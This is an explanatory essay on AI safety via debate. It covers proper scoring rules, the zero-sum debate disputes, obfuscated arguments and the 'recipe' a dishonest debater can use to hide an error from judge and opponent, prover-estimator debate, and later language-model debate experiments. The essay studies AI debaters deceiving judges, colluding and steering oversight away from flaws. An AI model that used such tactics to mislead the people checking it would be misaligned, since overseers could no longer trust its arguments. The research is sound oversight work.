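| The claim is false | 2% | −3.91 | −9.21 | +5.30 |

The honest debater usually loses by a tiny margin and occasionally wins by an enormous one. On average the lead is:

0.98 ln(0.98/0.9999) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 0.086 nats

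A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.086 nats is about an eighth of a bit. Over 100 debates, the honest debater would expect to lose about 2 points on the true claims and gain about 10.6 on the false ones, for a net gain of 8.6.

A debater's expected score is highest when they state the real probability. If the real probability is *p* and the debater states *q*, the expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Stating any other probability lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called KL distance, which is the name Barnes and Christiano use for their score.

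Training then has to reward the expected score itself. If a developer recorded only which debater scored higher, the honest debater would get credit in just 2 debates out of 100, and training would favour overconfidence again.

This fits badly with the team's 90% target for its human trials, because a debater can be completely honest about its uncertainty and still finish behind in nearly every debate. The advantage of honesty also takes many debates to appear. In 30 debates like the one above, there is a 55% chance that the claim is true every time and the overconfident debater never falls behind. Machine training can involve enough debates for the average to matter, but a small team of people arguing about physics would struggle to see the advantage.

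A more serious weakness is that the score depends on the judge's decision, which may be wrong. Suppose a claim is certainly true but judges wrongly reject claims like it 2% of the time. A debater who says 98% will then get a better average score than one who says 100%. So a proper scoring rule gives debaters a reason to report honestly what they expect the judge to conclude, which is the same as reporting the truth only if judges are reliable. The logarithm also makes the penalty for rare mistakes very large. A debater who says 0% and turns out to be wrong gets a score of minus infinity, so any practical version needs a floor on the probabilities that debaters can state.

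### Answers that depend on each other

Honest probabilities can be misleading if a debater has to state them one at a time. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the dishonest debater argues that if A and B are both true, the honest answer must be wrong. The honest debater has good independent reasons to believe its answer, so it knows that A and B can't both be true, but it has no idea which one is false.

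The honest debater could say that each claim has a 50% chance of being true. That is fair for each claim alone, but a judge who treats them as independent will multiply the figures and conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. The honest debater thinks the chance is zero but has no way to say so.

Under the team's rule, both debaters answer each question as if the questioner's answers to their own earlier questions were correct. The honest debater now gives A a 50% chance, and gives B a 0% chance *if A is true*. Multiplying those gives zero, the correct probability that A and B are both true.

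Conditioning also works for longer lists. Suppose the dishonest debater makes ten claims, and the honest debater knows only that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be it. Judged separately, each claim has a 90% chance of being true, and multiplying the ten probabilities gives 35%. With conditioning, the first claim still gets 90%. The second gets 8/9, because if the first is true, one of the remaining nine must be false. The third gets 7/8, the ninth gets 1/2 and the tenth gets zero, so the chance that all ten are true is zero.

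This makes the honest debater's position consistent, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. The honest debater is most doubtful about the tenth claim only because it comes last. If the dishonest debater had listed the claims in the opposite order, the honest debater would have been most doubtful about what is now the first claim.

Conditioning also makes the judge's work harder. The judge has to decide whether B would be true if A were true, using claims from a subject they don't understand. Checking whether B is actually true isn't enough. If A is the false claim, then B is true, and a judge who checked only B would rule against an honest debater who had given the right answer.

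### Whether one debater's gain must be the other's loss

The logarithmic score keeps debate zero-sum, since one debater's lead equals the other's deficit. In 2020, two people outside the team disagreed about whether debate should be zero-sum.

Vojtěch Kovařík (2020), in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, argued that debate stops working if the two sides share any interest. For example, a debater might notice a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but does better to keep quiet if it makes both debaters lose, a rule that sounds like a sensible way to encourage clarity. Kovařík expected most departures from strict opposition to create a similar trade-off between exposing flaws and protecting the debaters'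 shared reward.

Six days after *Debate update* appeared, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (Demski, 2020) argued for the opposite, that a player with nothing honest left to say should prefer to concede. In a zero-sum debate with one verdict at the end, a losing player has an incentive to keep inventing replies, because one of them might be the last thing the judge reads.

The proposed game scores each turn separately. One side makes a proposal, the two sides take turns, and after each turn there is some chance that the debate stops. The judge assesses every new contribution as if nobody will refute it. A player who seems to defeat the previous argument gets 1 point, and the player whose argument was defeated loses 2. In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it:

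1. One AI system recommends buying a kitten.
2. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking doughnuts to work instead. The judge is convinced, so the first system loses 2 points and the second gains 1.
3. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the people at work are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The judge is convinced again, so the first gains 1 point and the second loses 2.
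4. The second concedes.

The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate might stop at any moment. Let *p* be the chance that it stops after a dishonest reply, before the opponent can refute it. If the penalty for a defeat were 1 point, the reply would always earn 1 point and would lose 1 with probability 1 − *p*, for an average gain of *p*, so lying would always be slightly worthwhile. With a penalty of 2, the average is 1 − 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is negative as long as debates stop less than half the time. If *p* is 10%, a lie gains 0.1 points on average with a penalty of 1 and loses 0.8 with a penalty of 2.

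Demski saw another advantage in expecting both players to be honest. Developers who could detect lying inside a neural network could then penalise it. In an ordinary debate, the second player often has to defend a worse answer, so developers can't punish lying without punishing that player for taking part. But honest players concede almost immediately, which leaves little training data about the later stages of an argument.

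Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the uneven score can protect a liar. Suppose the first player lies and the second player has an honest refutation. The refutation would earn the second player 1 point, but the first player may have a dishonest comeback that would lose the second player 2 points. If the chance of a successful comeback is above 50%, the second player should concede, which leaves the lie unchallenged. In a zero-sum game, the second player would lose nothing by objecting. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

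Shah objected more generally that no scoring rule can solve the problem that worried Demski. If every argument, honest or not, has a reply that will convince the judge, nothing in the game distinguishes honest players from dishonest ones, however the points are divided. But if honest arguments eventually reach something that has no convincing reply, an honest player can get the last word in a long enough debate, and ordinary zero-sum scoring is enough.

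Demski largely accepted this and added a note to the post conceding that it gave little reason to prefer the new scoring. The remaining hope was that, even if convincing lies always exist, they are harder to find than honest refutations, so a system that was honest at the start of training might stay honest. Demski thought it would be difficult to become confident of that.

A member of the debate team raised the usual worry that debaters might collude if their interests weren't strictly opposed. In Demski's game, the judge assesses each statement on its merits and doesn't assume that unchallenged statements elsewhere in the argument are correct. The team member also objected that this would make very large arguments unusable, because a few bad claims anywhere would invalidate the whole tree. Demski replied that the proposal was meant only for problems with a short explanation that a judge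 can check, such as whether a delivery route is as short as somebody says it is.

The discussion also produced a good test for the OpenAI rules. One player says that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks this into smaller sums. The other says that it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. Asked about 2 + 3, this player can say that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on forever. Each step follows from the next, but the argument has no base case. Demski pointed out that a dishonest player who chooses the branch can keep the debate inside an argument like this, so that the honest argument is never examined.

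Shah agreed that the published rules allowed it, and suggested exploring both players' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work. Recursion payments should also help, since a player who keeps steering the debate into an endless argument has to keep paying. The team member replied that an endless argument loses to any answer whose supporting argument ends within the depth limit. If no answer has such an argument, the rules give debaters no reason to be honest.

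Shah made the stronger argument. Changing the scoring can discourage stalling and exaggeration, but it won't be enough if the judge finds a lie as defensible as the truth.

The table lists the rules the team had published by the end of 2020 and the failure each one addressed. Each date is that of the write-up describing the rule, and the team may have been using some of the rules earlier.

| Failure | Rule | Date |
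|---|---|---|
| Players avoid questions and change the subject | Explicit claims, objections and recursion on one dispute | February 2020 |
| One player sets the framework or gets the last word | Both players write their claims and objections at the same time | February 2020 |
| A player changes the meaning of a phrase between rounds | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater | February 2020 |
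| Nobody can copy a human debater | Good-faith backtracking, or a teammate who answers without seeing the later debate | February 2020, revised December 2020 |
| The wording of the physics problem is unclear | A question-definer who doesn't see the debate | December 2020 |
| It is unclear whether a claim counts as true | The judge picks the better of two answers to a question | December 2020 |
| True statements support a false conclusion | The meta-debate question | December 2020 (optional objections to structure in February) |
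| A player keeps returning to the same question | Recursion payments | December 2020 |
| Overconfident answers beat honest uncertainty | A proper scoring rule, with training on expected score | December 2020 |
| Separate probabilities misstate the chance that several claims are all true | Answers conditional on the questioner's earlier answers | December 2020 |

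## Obfuscated arguments, the failure that no rule removed

Most of these rules work only if the honest debater knows which part of the opponent's argument is wrong. By February 2020, the team had already seen a case where the honest debater didn't know this.

It came up in a debate about two water pipes and how far each would squirt. Barnes was playing both sides. She was sure that, ignoring friction, the two must squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine. But she also believed every step of an argument for the opposite answer:

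1. Where a fluid flows faster, its pressure is lower (Bernoulli's principle, for fluid that stays at the same height).
2. The principle holds as long as the fluid loses no energy.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. The principle seems to imply a higher pressure in one pipe than in the other.
5. So water from that pipe should squirt further.

As the honest player, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake. She was also playing the dishonest player, so that player wasn't hiding anything from her. AI debaters would be in much the same position, because they would be copies of one model.

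The perpetual motion argument is shorter and more convincing, so a judge might well have preferred it. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to depend on that preference, because a layperson would again have to weigh two whole arguments about an unfamiliar subject.

They also described a slightly different version of the prime-counting example. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only in short ranges and have to estimate the count in longer ones. They know the true total for a range of 1,024 short ones, and the dishonest debater adds 8 to it. At each split, this debater divides the error evenly so that neither half looks more suspicious. The honest debater has to guess which half to examine, and each guess leaves behind about half of the remaining error. After three splits, the count for the range under discussion is off by about 1. After ten, the range is short enough to count exactly, but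 the chance that it contains an error is at most 8 in 1,024, or less than 1%.

### Two arguments that look alike

By December 2020 the team considered obfuscated arguments the main obstacle to debate. Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know to be false. A few faulty steps make it invalid, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument is too long for anyone to find them by checking steps at random. The honest debater can truthfully say of any one step only that it has a small chance of being wrong.

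Judges can't solve this problem by rejecting long arguments that nobody can fully check, because some honest arguments are also long and depend on so many steps that a few errors would ruin them. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain an error, but that it is too hard to find.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that looks like it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know about the conclusion | It is false | It is true |
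| Faulty steps | A few, in unknown places | None |
| What the opponent tells the judge | "There is an error, but I can't find it" | "There is an error, but I can't find it" |
| What the judge finds by checking one step | Almost always correct | Always correct |

The judge therefore needs a policy for arguments in which nobody has found a flaw, but neither accepting them all nor rejecting them all works. The February rules required judges to accept such arguments, so a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated one. If judges reject them instead, a dishonest debater can defeat a long, correct argument just by casting doubt on it.

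The problem also arises only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. Convincing the judge is easy for a short proof in elementary algebra, because if two good mathematicians can't find a mistake, there probably isn't one. For other arguments, the claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or may know it only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to convey in a debate.

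### A recipe for hiding an error from both sides

A dishonest debater who knew where the error was would be in a weak position, because the opponent is a copy and would probably know as well. So the debater needs an argument whose error is hidden from both of them. Barnes and Christiano suggest building it like this:

1. Start with the answer to be defended.
2. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
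3. Check that the sub-claim has enough substance to support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Do the same for each of the new claims.

An argument for a false answer has to contain an error, in the sub-claim or in the step from the sub-claim to the answer. The honest debater would attack the sub-claim if it were obviously false, and the step if the sub-claim were obviously true. The 50% matters because at even odds the honest debater can't tell which to attack.

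Formal logic shows that this can go on indefinitely. Let F be a false statement, and let "⇒" mean "implies". An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false exactly when A is true, so exactly one of the two claims is false, but nobody knows which.

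To defend A, the debater picks another statement with even odds, B, and splits A into two claims:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend A ⇒ F, the debater does the same with a third statement, C:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| A | The other statement that matters | The only false claim | Chance |
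|---|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | (2.1) | 25% |
| True | C is false | (2.2) | 25% |
| False | B is true | (1.1) | 25% |
| False | B is false | (1.2) | 25% |

In the last row, for example, A and B are both false. B ⇒ A is then true because B is false. But (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is false because its first part is true and its second part is false, so (1.2) is the false claim. The other two claims are true because A ⇒ F is true whenever A is false.

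The same trick works on any claim. It splits a true claim into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. Each new level therefore doubles the number of claims without increasing the number of false ones. After ten levels, a false claim has been split into 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. An honest debater who picks a branch at random at each level has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching it, and would have to check 512 claims for an even chance of finding it.

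### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. In 2020 nobody could feasibly find those primes, but a computer can quickly run a test that shows the number isn't prime without revealing any factors.

The honest debater is asked whether the number has prime factors other than itself, and says that it does, because the number fails the test. To show that the test is reliable, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right about such numbers.

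The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which, every time the dishonest debater split the range this way, could factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that either the lemma or the step from it must be wrong and that it is too hard to work out which.

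Barnes and Christiano didn't think this case would cause trouble in a real debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably persuade a judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that there is none, whereas nobody expects the debaters to find the factors even if they exist. The team could also forbid arguments that search through an enormous list of possibilities.

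They were less optimistic about arguments that look more natural. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so even experts' failure to find a mistake isn't always strong evidence that an argument is correct.

### Why the earlier rules don't help

Recursion lets the honest debater lead the judge to a flaw, but in a ten-level obfuscated argument, the debater has to guess at every level which subclaim contains the flaw. The debate will almost certainly end at a true claim, which makes the whole argument look sound.

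Cross-examination forces the dishonest debater to settle on one meaning for each statement. In the logic example, every statement already has only one meaning, and a frozen copy of the debater can answer questions about the statements consistently without knowing where the error is.

The meta-debate question doesn't help either, because every inference in the logic example is valid. The four claims would prove F if they were all true.

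Recursion payments make matters worse for the honest debater. In the earlier illustration, a debater loses 1 point for each choice and earns 10 for winning. Ten choices would mean losing 10 points for about one chance in a thousand of winning, so the honest debater does better to stop. A judge who takes stopping to mean that there is no flaw worth looking for will be wrong.

If debaters can give probabilities, the honest debater can accurately say that each of the 1,024 claims has a 99.9% chance of being true, while the dishonest debater says 100%. A proper scoring rule would favour the honest debater on average, but only slightly, and only if judges were almost never wrong. If judges mistakenly reject 2% of true claims, they will do so about 20 times as often as they come across the false one.

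The team also met this difficulty when it drew argument trees for the *honest* answers to its physics questions. In two of these trees, the largest disagreement at the bottom was between about 100% and 96% confidence. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

Barnes told Filan that the team thought its rule changes had fixed ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point. She didn't think any further change of that kind would fix obfuscated arguments.

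### What debate can still guarantee

The PSPACE and NEXP results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real debaters to have. The team hoped that AI systems would have clever ways to represent huge arguments and could unpack just the parts a judge needed to see.

Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a realistic amount of computing (formally, an amount that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), judges can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which a debater can write out the whole argument for a checker. A debate may then be unnecessary, because both sides could write everything down and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for mistakes.

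This still covers arguments much too long for a person to read, because a training run can include far more checking than any person could do. But the arguments have to be small compared with the amount of computing used in training.

Debate can also work on a larger argument if it would take many errors to make the conclusion wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,024 claims, and its conclusion could be wrong only if at least a tenth of them were false. If the conclusion were wrong, checking 44 claims at random would find a false one about 99% of the time.

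Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small enough or robust enough. They pointed out that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more things than they can prove to a layperson step by step. For example, a physicist may know from experience that a problem is easier to solve by tracking energy than by adding up forces. Explaining the solution without relying on that instinct could take hundreds of steps, and the physicist might not spot an error in a rival argument that used none of their usual concepts.

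The team next turned to imitative generalisation. This method searches for written rules that people find plausible and that help them predict known examples. People then apply the rules to new cases, and a model learns to imitate them. Barnes told Filan that this seemed like the right sort of approach for knowledge learned from patterns in data, but that nobody had a version that looked likely to work.

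Obfuscated arguments also affect iterated amplification, a related method. In it, people answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and passing these to copies of a model, which learns from the people's answers. Someone can split a question into parts that the model can't answer. It may then be impossible to tell a good split from a bad one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

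### How strong the evidence is

The logic example proves that arguments of this kind exist. It doesn't show how easy they are to make about ordinary subjects, or whether judges could learn to recognise them.

The evidence for this is a set of argument trees that the team constructed. Barnes and Christiano published dishonest trees for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They said that, as far as they could tell, they could make such a tree for every physics question they had been studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in the published trees without going through every claim.

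They compared these with partly finished trees for honest answers, and found them surprisingly similar. Two had about 30 claims each, although less than half of either tree was complete. Another had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached something a judge could check. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had examined one of its claims, because the tree's author hadn't thought carefully enough about which sources the debater could quote. To fix this, the debater would have had to restructure that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the slight lift from the surrounding air.

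A reader asked whether the team had shown the dishonest trees to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. The answer was "Not systematically", with the added point that people might not be naturally very good at constructing these arguments, even if machine-learning models could be, which makes the problem harder to study with human players.

The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may be right to say "This way of setting up the problem feels messy," but a judge has no way to check it.

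When Barnes spoke to Filan in April 2021, she was fairly cautious about the evidence for the problem, though still pessimistic. She said the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and she didn't think it had "particularly firmly established" the problem or shown it in a way that other people should necessarily believe. She thought she might notice something suspicious in a debate about mechanics, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in one about quantum physics.

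By 2025 she had more doubts about the evidence. Commenting on a proposed solution, she wrote that the honest players in her experiments may not have used the right tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for every claim, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised.

If the honest players did use poor tactics, the trials are weaker evidence about debate than they seemed in 2020. A chain of thirty steps fails if any step is wrong, but a player with three separate reasons for the same answer can lose one and still support that answer. Nobody on the team tested how often the physics questions allowed for separate reasons. Michael and colleagues didn't encounter obfuscated arguments in their 2023 debates about reading comprehension, though answers to such questions rarely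 depend on long chains of reasoning.

### Prover-estimator debate

The main theoretical reply to the problem is the proposed solution that Barnes was commenting on. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a game in which the two players have different jobs. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true, not where her mistake is.

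A round goes like this:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for them, taking into account how they depend on each other.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the subject of the next round.

In each round of this zero-sum game, Bob's probabilities for the new subclaims are also compared with the one he gave earlier for the claim they support. If they are inconsistent, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the error and loses points if she got it wrong. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Bob's probability is compared with that decision.

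The logic example shows why this helps. When Alice claims A and A ⇒ F, Bob can say that exactly one of them is false, with each equally likely, which fits his earlier estimate that F is false. Alice can gain only by saying correctly whether 50% is too high or too low for one of the claims. Like Bob, she doesn't know, so on average she gains nothing. A flaw that neither player can find therefore helps Bob here, whereas it helped the dishonest side under the 2020 rules.

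An honest Alice should still be able to win. If Bob gives a low probability to something true, he must either keep giving bad probabilities until the human judge exposes him, or switch to good ones and contradict himself. The rewards grow from round to round, so Alice gains more by catching him than she lost in earlier rounds.

### The stability condition

Bob could abuse this game by casting slight doubt on each of many true claims. If Alice's argument depends on 100 steps all being right, Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being true and still say that the whole argument is certainly wrong, by claiming that exactly one unknown step is false. Each of his probabilities is nearly right, so Alice has little to gain by challenging any of them.

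The protocol is therefore guaranteed to accept an honest argument only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't cause a large error in the conclusion. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε.

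Their example is a claim that most published studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies. That is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. For an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100.

The value of ρ largely determines how practical the method is. If Bob chose branches at random, it would take about *q*ᵈ debates to expose a single hidden error in an argument with *q* subclaims per round and *d* rounds. With the new protocol, it takes about ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal. For ten subclaims and five rounds, that is 100,000 debates with random choice and 1,024 with the new protocol if ρ is 4.

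This reduction doesn't apply to an argument with the same structure as the logic example. Each claim rests on two others that must both be true, so ρ is 2, the same as the number of subclaims, and ten rounds take about 1,024 debates either way.

If an honest argument isn't stable, the protocol rejects it along with the obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving say this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because a dishonest Alice still gains nothing. They show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for the claims at the bottom of the tree, but leave open how often real questions meet that condition. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests treating mathematics separately by requiring proofs that a computer can check.

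The main theorem in an earlier version of the theory was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun then joined the project, found the error and fixed it. The corrected theorem proves that a good strategy for Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing than Alice's. The procedure in the proof requires the true answers, so it isn't a practical way to find that strategy, and training would have to find it by other means.

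Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving said in the 2025 discussion that the guarantee wouldn't hold if Alice were a much stronger or very different model, because she could then steer the debate through arguments that Bob couldn't assess.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she said the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

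She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also means ignoring many correct ones. The new protocol is more selective because it can still accept large arguments with plenty of independent support. It still rejects long chains in which every step matters, and the honest physics trees were partly of that kind.

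Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. *Avoiding Obfuscation* nevertheless argues that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on the exact way many imprecise judgements fit together. That seems reasonable for a review of drug trials, but less convincing for a physics problem whose answer follows from a long series of correct steps.

Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable if it was rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for anything they know. She thought the second possibility had clear exceptions, such as translation by a system that had learned a language without any translated examples.

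The other possibility is a protocol that can tell whether the debaters *would* know where to look if there were a flaw. This is the difference between the two sides of the RSA-2048 example. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is right, but nothing comparable tells them which range contains a factor. A protocol that detected this difference could accept some long, fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject. No published protocol does this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) still describes prover-estimator debate as a solution for problems that can be broken down in a sufficiently stable way.

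### An attempt to train models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models under the prover-estimator rules. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice claimed that one answer was correct and broke the claim down, and Bob estimated probabilities. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking the majority verdict.

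Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates for each question. Guan and Hou updated Bob after every round to bring his probabilities closer to the commercial models' verdicts, and used reinforcement learning to update Alice every fifth round.

Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, with rewards close to zero and estimates that still fluctuated widely. The largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

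A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. Alice's first subclaim didn't properly represent the claim it was meant to support, and the next had little to do with the first. Bob gave everything a probability near 50%, even though he could see the passage.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because the theory's incentives don't automatically produce something models can learn through training. Their results don't clearly distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the models were too weak to play. They themselves list model size among the likely causes and say that the results don't refute the theory.

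The experiment also didn't test obfuscation. The debates were shallow, and nobody planted hidden errors or measured whether Alice was producing them. Guan and Hou recommend training Bob alone until his probabilities are reliable, then training the two players together, and only then trying deep arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

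## What language-model debate kept, dropped and met again

Most people who have run debates since 2020 have gone back to free text, which the OpenAI team gave up in 2019. They kept the roles of the debaters and the judge but dropped the argument tree and recursion. Several of the failures from 2019 then came back, and became much easier to see in 2026, when researchers trained models to win debates.

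### The same roles, with a hidden text

In the OpenAI trials, the debaters knew more than the judge, and one of them had to defend a clearly worse answer. Later experiments, up to 2024, mostly kept both features but created the knowledge gap differently, by using QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The debaters can read the whole passage and the judge can't, so the debaters don't need more expertise than the judge. The OpenAI team had also tried questions about a hidden text before it settled on *Thinking Physics*.

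Some of these features were inherited from the OpenAI trials, while others are only similar. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) cites the trials and compares its own format with them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) lists *Debate update* among the earlier tests of the method. But *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same roles without citing the trials, and those roles may have come from the 2018 proposal alone.

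Assigning a debater the wrong answer is useful for testing judges, because it guarantees a lie to catch. It is less suited to training, because a model can't learn to give better answers if the experimenter picks them. Google DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested a compromise in which one debater defended the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent had to defend the other. Judges were far more likely to notice a wrong choice by the first debater than one by a single adviser. By 2026, the usual format had a model propose its own answer and a critic respond to it.

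### Why Anthropic and NYU left out the argument tree

The clearest decision against imposed structure is in a research agenda that Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham drafted for Anthropic and New York University. Anthropic published the agenda's main features, including "No externally-imposed structure", in an update on debate experiments from autumn 2023. The debaters learn what convinces the judge, while the judge learns from questions with known answers which habits of judging lead to correct verdicts. Any norms, such as punishing a player who ignores a question, have to develop through that process.

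Under this agenda, the judge reads a single continuous transcript and evaluates the entire argument. There is no tree, and nobody asks the judge to concentrate on one disputed point. Bowman and Lanham expected this to make debate less brittle. A judge who has read everything can treat a slip in one supporting claim as minor, whereas under the February 2020 rules it could decide the debate.

They acknowledged that some questions would take an extreme amount of work to settle and that others might be impossible to settle, because the judge has to read the whole argument instead of following one path through it.

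The agenda also allows a debate to end undecided if neither side makes a complete, convincing case. This rule addresses obfuscated arguments, since a judge who can't find the flaw in a long argument doesn't have to accept it. A dishonest debater can still force a draw. The stated aim is for the judge to learn whatever the stronger debater could fully justify. That is much less than debate would achieve under the 2018 theory, but fairly close to what Barnes and Christiano thought it could still guarantee.

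In effect, the agenda relies less on the rules and more on training the judge. The OpenAI team looked for rules that a careful layperson could apply after reading some instructions, while Bowman and Lanham wanted to train the judge extensively against a fixed group of debaters.

Anthropic's first experiments tested only part of this. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater, a version of Claude 2, wrote one opening argument without seeing the other's. With training, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%. This is decent evidence that a judge can learn to read arguments, but it can't show whether good norms emerge when debaters respond to each other.

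### Quotations as firm ground

A debate has to reach a point that the judge can check. In the prime-counting example, the players reach that point by repeatedly splitting a claim, whereas with a hidden text, a debater can reach it in one move by quoting the text.

The debater marks some words as a quotation, and a program labels the quotation verified if those exact words appear in the story and unverified if they don't. The experimenters tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. In Anthropic's version, even an accidental copying error makes a quotation unverified.

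One question that Parrish and colleagues used asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship saying that its masters would be displeased if a passenger arrived damaged, then argued that bounty hunters typically make this demand. The quotation is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quoted the ship saying that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

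This is the old trick of using a true statement to support a false conclusion. A physics debater had to answer it by teaching the judge the right principle, whereas here the opponent could simply produce a better quotation.

Khan and colleagues think that debate in their setting depends on the checking tool. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up another version of the story, and a judge who hasn't read the story couldn't tell. For other subjects, they suggest using simulators or experimental data instead. The OpenAI team had avoided physics questions that observation alone could settle.

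How much the arguing contributes is also uncertain. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* points out that in Khan and colleagues' data, judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds didn't help either. In debates about short stories, much of the benefit may come from having two motivated people or models search for the relevant passage.

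### The story debates of 2022–2024

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a story wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, but the arguments didn't make readers more accurate. The two-turn version added written replies. Its 16 judges had five minutes for each judgment and could look at the story, so they may not have needed the arguments much.

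Michael and colleagues widened the gap. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters after each round, and decided when to stop. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and by the end they had revealed an average of 3.5% of the story. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge heard from a single unopposed adviser.

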